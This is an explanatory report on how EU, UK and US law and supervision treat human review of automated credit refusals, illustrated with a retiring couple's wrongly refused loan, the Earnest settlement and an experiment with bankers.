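Banks and consumer advocates have reason to disagree about whether the Act covers simple scorecards, which predate the current interest in AI. The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every automated decision-making system is covered. Rules written entirely by people fall outside the definition, so the German managers who insisted that their system was not AI may have been legally right. If so, the Act would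 not protect the retiring couple. A scorecard whose points a statistician has calculated from past loans is closer to meeting the definition.

Banks argue that such scorecards do not pose the problems that led to the Act. An underwriter can read every factor and its weight, supervisors have examined these models for years, and applicants already have rights under data protection and consumer law. Extra documentation and testing would cost money without making the scorecard easier to understand. Sebastien de Brouwer, deputy chief executive of the European Banking Federation, told Insurance Journal that Europe's tighter oversight of AI could leave its banks with higher costs, though he was not speaking specifically about scorecards. An exemption might also encourage lenders to choose simple models over opaque ones.

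Consumer advocates' strongest argument for keeping all consumer credit scoring in the high-risk category is that a refusal does the same harm whatever technique produced it. A scorecard can deduct points for living in a poor postcode as consistently as a neural network can, and even a long-established scorecard may be unfair if the bank built it from decades of biased decisions. An exemption based on technique would also give lenders a reason to dispute how their software is classified.

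The consumer side has the better argument about whether someone should oversee these systems. The banks' point about simplicity is a good reason for lighter oversight, which Article 14 already allows. A provider should have little trouble helping an underwriter understand a one-page scorecard. But Article 14's proportionality does not reduce the cost of the Act's other requirements, so banks could fairly ask for simpler paperwork.

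A full exemption for scorecards that count as AI would be harder to get. The Commission can add new conditions to the Article 6(3) filter, but scorecards would still fail it because they profile people. Exempting them would require changing either the Annex III entry or the ban on exempting systems that profile people.

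## The United Kingdom: rules on outcomes and accountability

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its financial regulators apply the same rules to a loan officer, a scorecard and a neural network, so a lender has little to gain from arguing that its scorecard is not AI. Most of these rules concern results. A named manager must answer for the lending system, customers should get good outcomes, and larger banks should control the risks of their models. None of these rules requires a person to approve each refusal. An applicant's right to human intervention comes from data protection law, which Parliament relaxed in 2025.

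The regulators have chosen not to write an AI rulebook. Jessica Rusu, chief data, information and intelligence officer at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told MPs that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained in December 2025 that the technology changes "every three to six months" (Braidwood, 2026). That is a good reason not to write detailed rules for AI agents, but a weaker one for credit scoring, which has changed much more slowly.

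### The manager who answers for the model

The Senior Managers Regime is binding. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, explains how it works. A firm gives named people responsibility for the main parts of its business, records each person's duties in a formal statement and asks the FCA to approve the appointments. Each manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area.

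The regime has no separate post for AI, so a lender might make its chief risk officer or its head of retail lending responsible for the model that refuses loans. That manager doesn't have to read applications, but should know which refusals go out without review, who tests the model and how often staff reverse its decisions. Suppose a branch adviser reports in March that the system treats people about to retire as having no income. If the manager promptly sends such applications to underwriters, they have probably taken reasonable steps, even if a few applicants are still wrongly refused, but they would find it much harder to justify doing nothing until September.

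Managers cannot shift their responsibility to the software. AI systems have no legal personality, as Mills notes, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The FCA repeated in November 2026 that firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Mills argues that personal accountability could deter firms from treating fines as a cost of growth. Personal accountability offers less to an individual applicant. The retiring couple whose severance payment the system ignored would have no claim against the manager, and the FCA would be unlikely to investigate one mistaken refusal. The manager also has more reason to prevent bad loans, which appear in the accounts, than mistaken refusals, which are found only if someone looks for them.

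### A good outcome for a refused applicant

The Consumer Duty gives lenders a reason to check outcomes for retail customers, because its binding FCA rules require firms to act to deliver good ones. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026) discusses the Duty's three general rules: firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers to pursue their financial objectives.

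A refusal can be a good outcome if the applicant could not have afforded the loan. The couple's refusal was a bad outcome, and a foreseeable one if staff knew the application form had no space for a severance payment. CCTA's *Look before you leap*, an article by a lending software vendor, warns that overly rigid criteria may exclude customers who could manage credit, contrary to the Duty's aim. The vendor has an interest in selling lenders more flexible software, but the couple's case supports the point.

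Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get. After reviewing this monitoring, the FCA said in July 2026 that it expected a proportionate approach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). Smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm.

A hypothetical lender's software refuses 8,000 loan applications a month. To monitor it, underwriters pick 200 of these refusals at random, phone the applicants to ask about anything the form left out, and find six people who should have got the loan. That 3% rate suggests about 240 mistaken refusals a month, although the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 100 or 500. At half an hour per file, reviewing the sample takes 100 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for reviewing every refusal.

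If five of the six were about to retire, the lender would know what to fix, and future applicants would benefit. But the sample would directly help only six of the roughly 240 people refused by mistake that month. The lender would have to search its past refusals for similar cases to help the rest. The main weakness of regulating by outcomes is that a firm can have good procedures and improving results while a particular applicant still has the wrong decision.

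Even so, the Duty may require the lender to make a person available. Mills says firms may still need human involvement in customer support for complex or sensitive issues, which could include helping a recently bereaved applicant who cannot follow an automated appeal. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the lender and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can consider whether the lender treated them fairly.

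### The model risk principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The principles are guidance and apply only to banks, building societies and major investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. They therefore exclude many small banks and all non-bank lenders, though the Consumer Duty still covers these firms.

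The five principles of SS1/23 cover how a bank identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage from their weaknesses. A model is broadly any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into an output. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based systems that have a material effect on business decisions. The German managers' argument that their rating system was only a set of rules would therefore do little to exempt it here.

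A bank that uses a model to refuse loans should record the model in an inventory, assign it to a risk tier, and have people who did not build it check that it works. A senior manager should be responsible for the whole framework. If the validators found that the model counted a severance payment as no income, the bank could restrict the model's use and send the affected applications to underwriters until it fixed the fault. Under SS1/23, human review is one possible remedy for a known weakness.

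A model's tier depends on its complexity and materiality, and materiality mostly reflects the model's importance to the bank. A bank with £40 billion of mortgages and £50 million of personal loans could put its personal loan model in a low tier, however much the model's refusals harmed applicants. The EU's capital rules have the same limitation.

### What firms and officials think of the human in the loop

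The Bank of England held three roundtables on AI in late 2025, for UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. Participants supported the PRA's approach, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance specific to AI.

Participants also thought that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several said that the usual method of validating a model, which relies on understanding how its inputs produce its outputs, would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The Bank reported the firms' views without adopting them. The firms know how their systems work, but they would also save money if they needed fewer reviewers, and the sectors represented did not include consumer groups.

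The AI Consortium, a forum the Bank and the FCA run with industry and academic members, discussed the same problem in February 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that keeping a person in the loop could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents and moved them from the back office into market-facing work. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, instead of its outputs.

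Members also asked whether special controls for novel AI uses were compatible with technology neutrality. Some replied that principles such as consumer protection apply whatever the technology, while those working on the question thought a few high-risk uses might need their own safeguards, such as automatic circuit breakers. The two positions are compatible because a neutral rule can require every lender to prevent foreseeable harm, and a lender that uses AI agents may need a circuit breaker to comply when one that uses a scorecard does not.

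In the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members observed that human-in-the-loop review "may not be practical in all contexts". They suggested exercises in which staff try to anticipate how a system might fail, for instance when it receives unfamiliar data. Such an exercise could have exposed the severance problem before the couple applied, if someone had imagined an applicant with savings and no salary.

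Members at the June meeting also heard that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to apply controls proportionately. One group proposed taking mitigating factors into account. If human review were such a factor, this would allow the same circular reasoning as Singapore's method. The minutes do not represent the views of the Bank, the FCA or the members' employers. The co-chairs said the groups' work would go into a final publication later in 2026.

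The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives who, as Alexander reported in May, emphasised overall accountability also considered human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They were not talking about older models, so their remarks do not settle whether a person should check a scorecard's refusals. Even if oversight of individual outputs is inadequate alone, it may still be worth having, especially for someone whose application is wrongly decided.

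### The Mills Review on assisting and deciding

Sheldon Mills's review, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions. Its recommendations do not bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide what to do with them.

Mills describes five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous. In lending, they might look like this:

- **Operator:** an underwriter asks the AI to summarise an application.
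- **Collaborator:** the underwriter and the AI work through the applicant's finances together.
- **Consultant:** the AI recommends a refusal, and the underwriter decides.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares the refusal, and the underwriter authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI refuses applicants within set limits, and staff monitor the results.

Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well for the first three roles. Oversight becomes harder when people only approve the AI's actions. When they only observe, a firm may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control, although a senior manager remains accountable. No firm that responded wanted to change the accountability model, but many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

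Automatic loan refusals are hard to place in this scheme. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and cites the automatic assessment of loan applications as a process where adding AI does not change the human role. This is true only because lenders had removed the person long before. Even when a lender refuses an applicant using a twenty-year-old scorecard, people merely observe the system. If the FCA follows Mills's advice to monitor the *transition* to greater autonomy, it could overlook lending decisions in which people became observers years ago.

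Mills expects firms to decide where to place a person based on risk, with more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for those that are valuable or material to the customer. A loan refusal can fit both descriptions. The bank can reverse it in a minute by approving the loan, but by then the applicant may have lost the house or taken a more expensive loan. Reversibility is therefore a good test only if the firm considers what the customer can undo. Mills also lists decisions about extending credit among the consequential ones for which controls matter most, which suggests that refusals need the stronger controls.

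Mills warns that overloaded or poorly informed reviewers may accept the model's output too readily, so a firm cannot rely merely on having a human in the loop. It needs to specify what the reviewer should do, what information they see, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they escalate a problem. For the couple, the information would matter most, since an underwriter who saw only the form would have confirmed the refusal.

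The review recommends that the FCA clarify how the existing rules apply as AI becomes more autonomous, and ask for stronger evidence that firms' controls work. It does not recommend requiring a human to approve credit decisions.

### The right to human intervention

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Braidwood gives their start date as 5 February 2026. The articles are binding and apply regardless of the lender's size or how it rates the model.

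Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In judging whether involvement was meaningful, a firm must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. As before, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. The safeguards in Article 22C require the lender to give applicants information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, so these definitions could change without a new Act.

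The main change is that a lender no longer needs one of the old exceptions, such as necessity for a contract, to automate an ordinary refusal. The table shows the effect in four invented cases.

| Case | Under the old Article 22 | Under Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a loan that employees could easily have assessed | Lawful only if an exception applied | Lawful with the safeguards |
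| Software refuses a loan partly because of health data | Lawful only in narrow cases, such as explicit consent | Still lawful only in narrow cases |
| An employee confirms each refusal without reading the file | Probably solely automated, so the bank needed an exception | Probably solely automated, so the applicant gets the safeguards |
| An underwriter studies the file and refuses the loan | Not covered | Not covered |

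A lender therefore has less reason than before to consider whether people could make the decision. It also has less reason to employ token reviewers, because automating openly no longer risks making the decision itself unlawful. By pretending to involve a person, it could avoid only the duty to provide the safeguards.

The couple could use Article 22C to explain the severance payment to an employee with the power to change the decision. If an underwriter had properly considered their application but overlooked the payment, the couple would not have this right, whereas the EU's Consumer Credit Directive would still entitle them to a review. It is also uncertain whether a credit bureau's score can itself be a decision in the UK. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU's court delivered it after the UK had left the EU.

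The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has issued guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. In 2025 the ICO promised to update its guidance on automated decisions and to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Its guidance does not bind the courts, but a lender whose reviewers merely confirm the system's refusals would struggle to persuade the ICO that those reviewers were meaningfully involved.

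Applicants need more than a legal right to contest a decision. Mills points out that they must also be able to recognise that something has gone wrong, and that firms must keep records and understand the decision well enough to explain it. The FCA has run an experiment on how well explanations help people spot errors in credit decisions.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial authorities, criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee thought this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules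 apply to AI and what the regulator expects of senior managers.

The FCA maintained that it would not write AI-specific rules, but promised more guidance. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and its schemes for testing AI. According to LawFuel, the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

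The FCA has met the committee's deadline and addressed the two subjects that matter most for refused loans. Firms had welcomed the absence of AI rules, but LawFuel notes that they found it hard to tell how existing rules applied in untested situations. Examples should help them, and will make it harder for a senior manager to claim not to know what reasonable steps involve. Enforcement may follow. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers predict the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies.

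The committee's criticism is harder to answer where the harm comes from many firms at once. Mills warns that lenders using similar credit models could all withdraw from the same group of customers. Suppose five lenders buy the same model, which ignores severance payments. Each refuses only a few retiring couples a month, too few to stand out in its own monitoring, and each has a senior manager who has taken reasonable steps. A couple refused by all five could ask each lender for human intervention, but only a regulator that compared the lenders' results would be likely to find the common cause.

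## The United States: reasons for refusal without a general right to review

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, but no federal law requires it to have a person reconsider the application. The duty to give reasons applies whether an underwriter, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. A separate law lets consumers dispute information in their credit bureau files. Federal bank supervisors let each bank decide on human review based on its assessment of risk. Colorado and California have added rights to human review that should apply from January 2027, but California's will rarely help someone refused a personal loan.

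### What a refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, sets out the details. Both are binding, and an applicant can sue a private lender that breaks them. The Act covers business as well as consumer credit, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). It therefore protects companies that apply for loans, whereas neither of the EU's rights to human intervention does.

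A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must either give the reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender does not have to give reasons to someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000, because Regulation B does not treat an accepted counteroffer as an adverse decision.

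The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless the lender does the same to substantially all accounts of that class, according to the law firm Venable (2023). The cardholder whose limit the bank cut by three quarters would therefore get a notice. But the bank has 30 days from the cut to send it, so a shop might decline her card weeks before the notice arrived.

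Under Regulation B, lenders cannot tell applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must be specific and, in a passage quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The official commentary on Regulation B, cited by the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repayment. For example, a lender might have to tell a borrower that the age of the car she wanted to buy counted against her.

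However, the commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it mattered. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The EU's top court went further in the Dun & Bradstreet case, requiring an explanation of how the company had actually used the customer's data.

### One couple, two mistakes

Suppose an American bank refuses the retiring couple after its system ignores their severance payment. This time, the man's credit file also contains a defaulted car loan belonging to a stranger with the same name. The bank approves applicants who score at least 100 points. The table compares the couple's invented scores with two averages.

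| Factor | The couple | Applicants who barely passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Savings | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Years with the bank | 5 | 27 | 20 |
| **Total** | **45** | **102** | **125** |

The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods of finding the principal reasons for a low score, though the regulation does not require any particular method. In both, the bank picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. If the bank uses the average of applicants who barely passed, the couple's largest shortfalls are in income (30 points) and years with the bank (22). If it uses the average of all applicants, the largest are in income (40) and credit history (35). A bank that gave two reasons could therefore keep credit history out of the letter by choosing the first method.

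The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) makes up for this. A lender that refuses someone even partly because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The man would find the stranger's car loan and dispute it. The bureau would usually have 30 days to investigate, and would have to delete the loan if it was wrong or couldn't be verified. His credit history would then score 40 points instead of 10, without anyone at the bank reviewing the refusal.

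If the couple applied again, they would score 75 points and the bank would refuse them again. The FCRA's dispute process covers the bureau's file, not a figure that the bank derived from its own application form. The figure is also true, since the man has no salary. The second refusal letter would probably give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the reasons on Regulation B's sample form. The couple might guess that the bank had overlooked the severance payment and send in the pension letter, but nobody at the bank would have to read it. If someone did read it and gave the couple 30 points for income, they would score 105 and get the loan.

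Regulation B forbids lenders to disregard income on the grounds that it comes from a pension. This gives the couple an argument, but not a strong one, because a lender may consider how likely the income is to continue, and this pension has not started yet. Some lenders reconsider refusals when customers phone, but federal law does not require them to.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how lenders should explain decisions by complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so opaque that a lender might not know why they refused someone. The CFPB said the lender must still give specific reasons, which in effect meant that lenders should not use a model they could not explain. In its 2023 circular, it warned lenders against relying on the sample form when the form's reasons did not match the real ones. For example,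 if a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she used, the CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, along with its guidance on unfavourable changes to existing credit and on how to investigate disputed credit reports. The circulars interpreted duties that Congress and Regulation B had imposed, and those duties still bind lenders. Regulation B does not let a lender tick the closest reason on the sample form if the true reason is missing from it. For example, if a bank's neural network refused an applicant because of her profession, the bank still cannot tell her that her income was too low.

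The withdrawal matters more for how much detail a lender must give. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. Their argument has some merit, because the commentary allows bare phrases such as "length of residence", which is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's objection to "purchasing history". A lender that uses such a phrase no longer contradicts a CFPB circular in force, but a court could still find the phrase too vague.

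### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, which direct credit to disadvantaged groups. It does not list adverse action notices. A separate 2026 CFPB rule covers data on small business lending, and lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

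A practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms a protected group more than others. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB now holds that ECOA does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, and that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. A system that does not count severance payments as income will mostly refuse people in their sixties. Under the older reading, the couple could have argued that this was unlawful age discrimination even if nobody at the bank intended it, and the bank would have had to justify the practice. They could still try, because Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

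The change leaves applicants more dependent on the refusal letter, which cannot show a pattern of bias across many decisions.

### What the banking agencies expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They expect the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

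The approach is risk-based. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much the bank relies on it for business decisions. If a bank classifies a model as immaterial, it can do little more than record it and monitor its performance. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model that wrongly refuses a few hundred good borrowers a year could easily qualify as low-risk, much as it could under the UK's model risk principles.

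The guidance deals with human judgement at several points, but not with a person overriding the model's decision on a single applicant. Experts who are independent enough to be objective should challenge a model's assumptions, and the people who use it should report unexpected results. If a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the bank should test that judgement against actual outcomes. When a model's performance deteriorates, the bank may apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. For example, an overlay might add points for every applicant with a large severance payment, rather than approving only the couple, as an override would.

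The OCC (1997) warned that "excessive overrides" could undermine a credit scoring model. A commentator in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* explained that such overrides raise a fairness concern because the bank may not be holding all its applicants to the same criteria. In 2011 the agencies told banks to track overrides and treated a high rate as a sign that the model might need revising. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both the 1997 and 2011 guidance.

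The agencies' silence neither discourages nor encourages human review. But under the earlier guidance, a bank whose underwriters reversed a third of its refusals was clearly advised to find out why. The new guidance offers only general advice on monitoring and user feedback.

### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote to the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their existing risk management and governance. The guidance also excludes rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it would not cover the German banks' rating system if the managers' description is correct.

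The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, which the OCC took from an executive order. The framework creates no expectations for banks, but it covers credit decisions, and examiners should adapt their work to the materiality of each use, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

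The OCC takes a risk-based approach to human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may choose between human approval in advance and active monitoring based on the possible consequences, how autonomous the system is, how easily the bank can reverse the system's actions, and how many decisions the system handles. Considering the number of decisions could disadvantage refused applicants, because the lenders that refuse the most people would have the strongest justification for not reviewing those refusals.

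The OCC (2026) also says that a bank may rate risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. But the OCC also lets the degree of human oversight influence the rating, so a bank could fall into the circular reasoning that Singapore's method allows.

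The table shows how the two documents and the duty to give reasons apply to four ways of refusing a consumer loan at a large national bank.

| The bank refuses the loan using | 2026 model guidance | OCC examiner framework | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by managers | Probably does not apply | Probably little relevance | Applies |
| A statistical scorecard | Applies if complex enough to count as a model | Little relevance | Applies |
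| A neural network that predicts default | Applies | Little relevance | Applies |
| An agent built on a large language model | Does not apply | Relevant | Applies |

About 79% of American banks have a state supervisor (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*) as well as a federal one. In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Further federal guidance may follow. In April, the three federal agencies said they planned to ask the industry for information on its use of AI. In June, The Financial Express reported that regulators were questioning banks about AI but were not yet being prescriptive.

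### Colorado's qualified right to a reviewer

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It dropped several of the earlier law's procedural duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

As of early December 2026, refused applicants in Colorado cannot yet use the new law, which should take effect on 1 January 2027. Two things could delay it. The state's attorney general has to write the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), and the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

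The law covers technology that processes personal data to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, as quoted by Baker Botts, if the technology materially influences the result. A lender could not avoid the law by having an underwriter sign each refusal. An adverse outcome includes a materially worse price, so a borrower offered 19% instead of 8% would have rights even if she took the loan. Particle News reports that the law covers financial institutions.

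The lender must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the attorney general's rules will clarify what the explanation must include. The applicant may also ask the lender to correct inaccurate personal data and to provide meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

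This would get a person to read the retiring couple's pension letter, unless the bank could show that a review was not commercially reasonable. If half an hour of an underwriter's time costs $25, a bank that expects to earn $600 from the loan would struggle to show that. A shop that expects to earn $15 from a $300 instalment plan would have a better case. The exception therefore makes the right weakest for small loans, which matter most to people with little money. Lenders could also use it to argue that reviews are unreasonable in bulk, even when any single one would be cheap.

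A violation can cost a lender up to $20,000. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the lender 60 days to correct the violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. If a bank ignored the couple's request, it could still avoid a penalty by reviewing their application after the attorney general wrote to it.

### California's appeal option and its exemptions

California's privacy agency has issued binding rules on automated decision-making technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations have been in force since 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's. A lender falls outside them if a person understands the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information,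 and has the authority to change the decision.

Consumers can opt out of automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions on loans. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must be able to interpret the output, must consider what the consumer submits and must have the power to overturn the decision. A lender would usually prefer appeals, since it could keep refusing people automatically and use reviewers only for those who object. The couple would probably also do better with an appeal, because after a refusal they would know that something had gone wrong.

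California lists lending among its significant decisions, but its statute exempts most of the data that consumer lenders use. It exempts personal information that banks collect under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, including the information on an ordinary application for a personal loan. It also exempts much of the data that the FCRA regulates.

Oddly, the exemption may deny people borrowing for household needs a right to appeal that business borrowers have. Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers financial products for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover a self-employed baker who applies for a loan to buy an oven. If software refused her application, she might well be able to appeal to a person under California's rules, although the exemption for credit report data would still limit her rights. The couple could not appeal under those rules, even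 though they need the money to live on.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applicants. No court tested the allegations, which are unusual because they concern the company's people as well as its models.

One allegation concerned Earnest's use of the cohort default rate in its model for refinancing student loans. This rate measures how many of a college's former students default on their loans. A nurse with a good salary and a clean credit record could score worse because other people from her college had struggled to repay. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had not tested its models properly for such effects. Earnest also had a "knockout" rule that automatically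 refused applicants without at least a green card.

One allegation was that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Suppose two underwriters each judged 100 similar borderline applications, and one approved 70 while the other approved 40. If the stricter underwriter handled most applications from one college, a model trained on both underwriters' decisions would learn to score applicants from that college lower, even if its graduates repaid as reliably as anyone else. A model trained on repayment records would not make this particular mistake.

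Adding a human reviewer would not necessarily have helped. An underwriter with the same habits as those whose decisions had trained the model would tend to agree with it, so an error they shared would appear to be independently confirmed. Research is needed to establish whether underwriters are generally less biased than models. Earnest first needed a consistent standard for its underwriters to apply and a record of how they applied it.

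The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Applicants usually cannot tell when a plausible reason is false, which is a weakness of a system built on refusal letters. Finding the alleged inaccuracies took an investigator with access to the company's models and records.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for unfair effects, keep written policies and internal controls on their use, and report to the Attorney General. The claim about the cohort default rate was a disparate-impact claim, a type the CFPB no longer recognises under ECOA. But the Attorney General also relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB's change to Regulation B does not alter, so Massachusetts could bring a similar case today.

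## Experiments and lender data on human review

Most rules on human review are based on the idea that a person reviewing an automated refusal can improve on it. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving bankers AI advice, comparing underwriters with a machine at the same lender, interviewing bank staff, and asking consumers to find mistakes in credit decisions. These methods address different questions. For example, an underwriter could be worse than a model at deciding applications overall but still be good at catching the few that the model gets badly wrong.

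### Bankers who disregarded good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. About half worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

To get borrowers whose repayments they could observe, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in February 2023. Each received a loan of 100 points in a game. The loan grew to 300 points, and the borrower could return any amount to the lender, including nothing. On average, borrowers returned 108 points.

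The team then trained two models to predict who would repay well. Both used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a questionnaire. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" AI left out. That summer, each banker saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. Some bankers worked alone, while others saw the ratings of one of the two models.

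| Bankers' group | Average repayment from the borrowers they chose | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109 | – |
| Fair AI | 107 | 115 |
| Generic AI | 110 | 120 |

The bankers who worked alone chose borrowers about as well as random selection would have, and the AI's advice did not improve their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals in the two sectors chose the higher-rated applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

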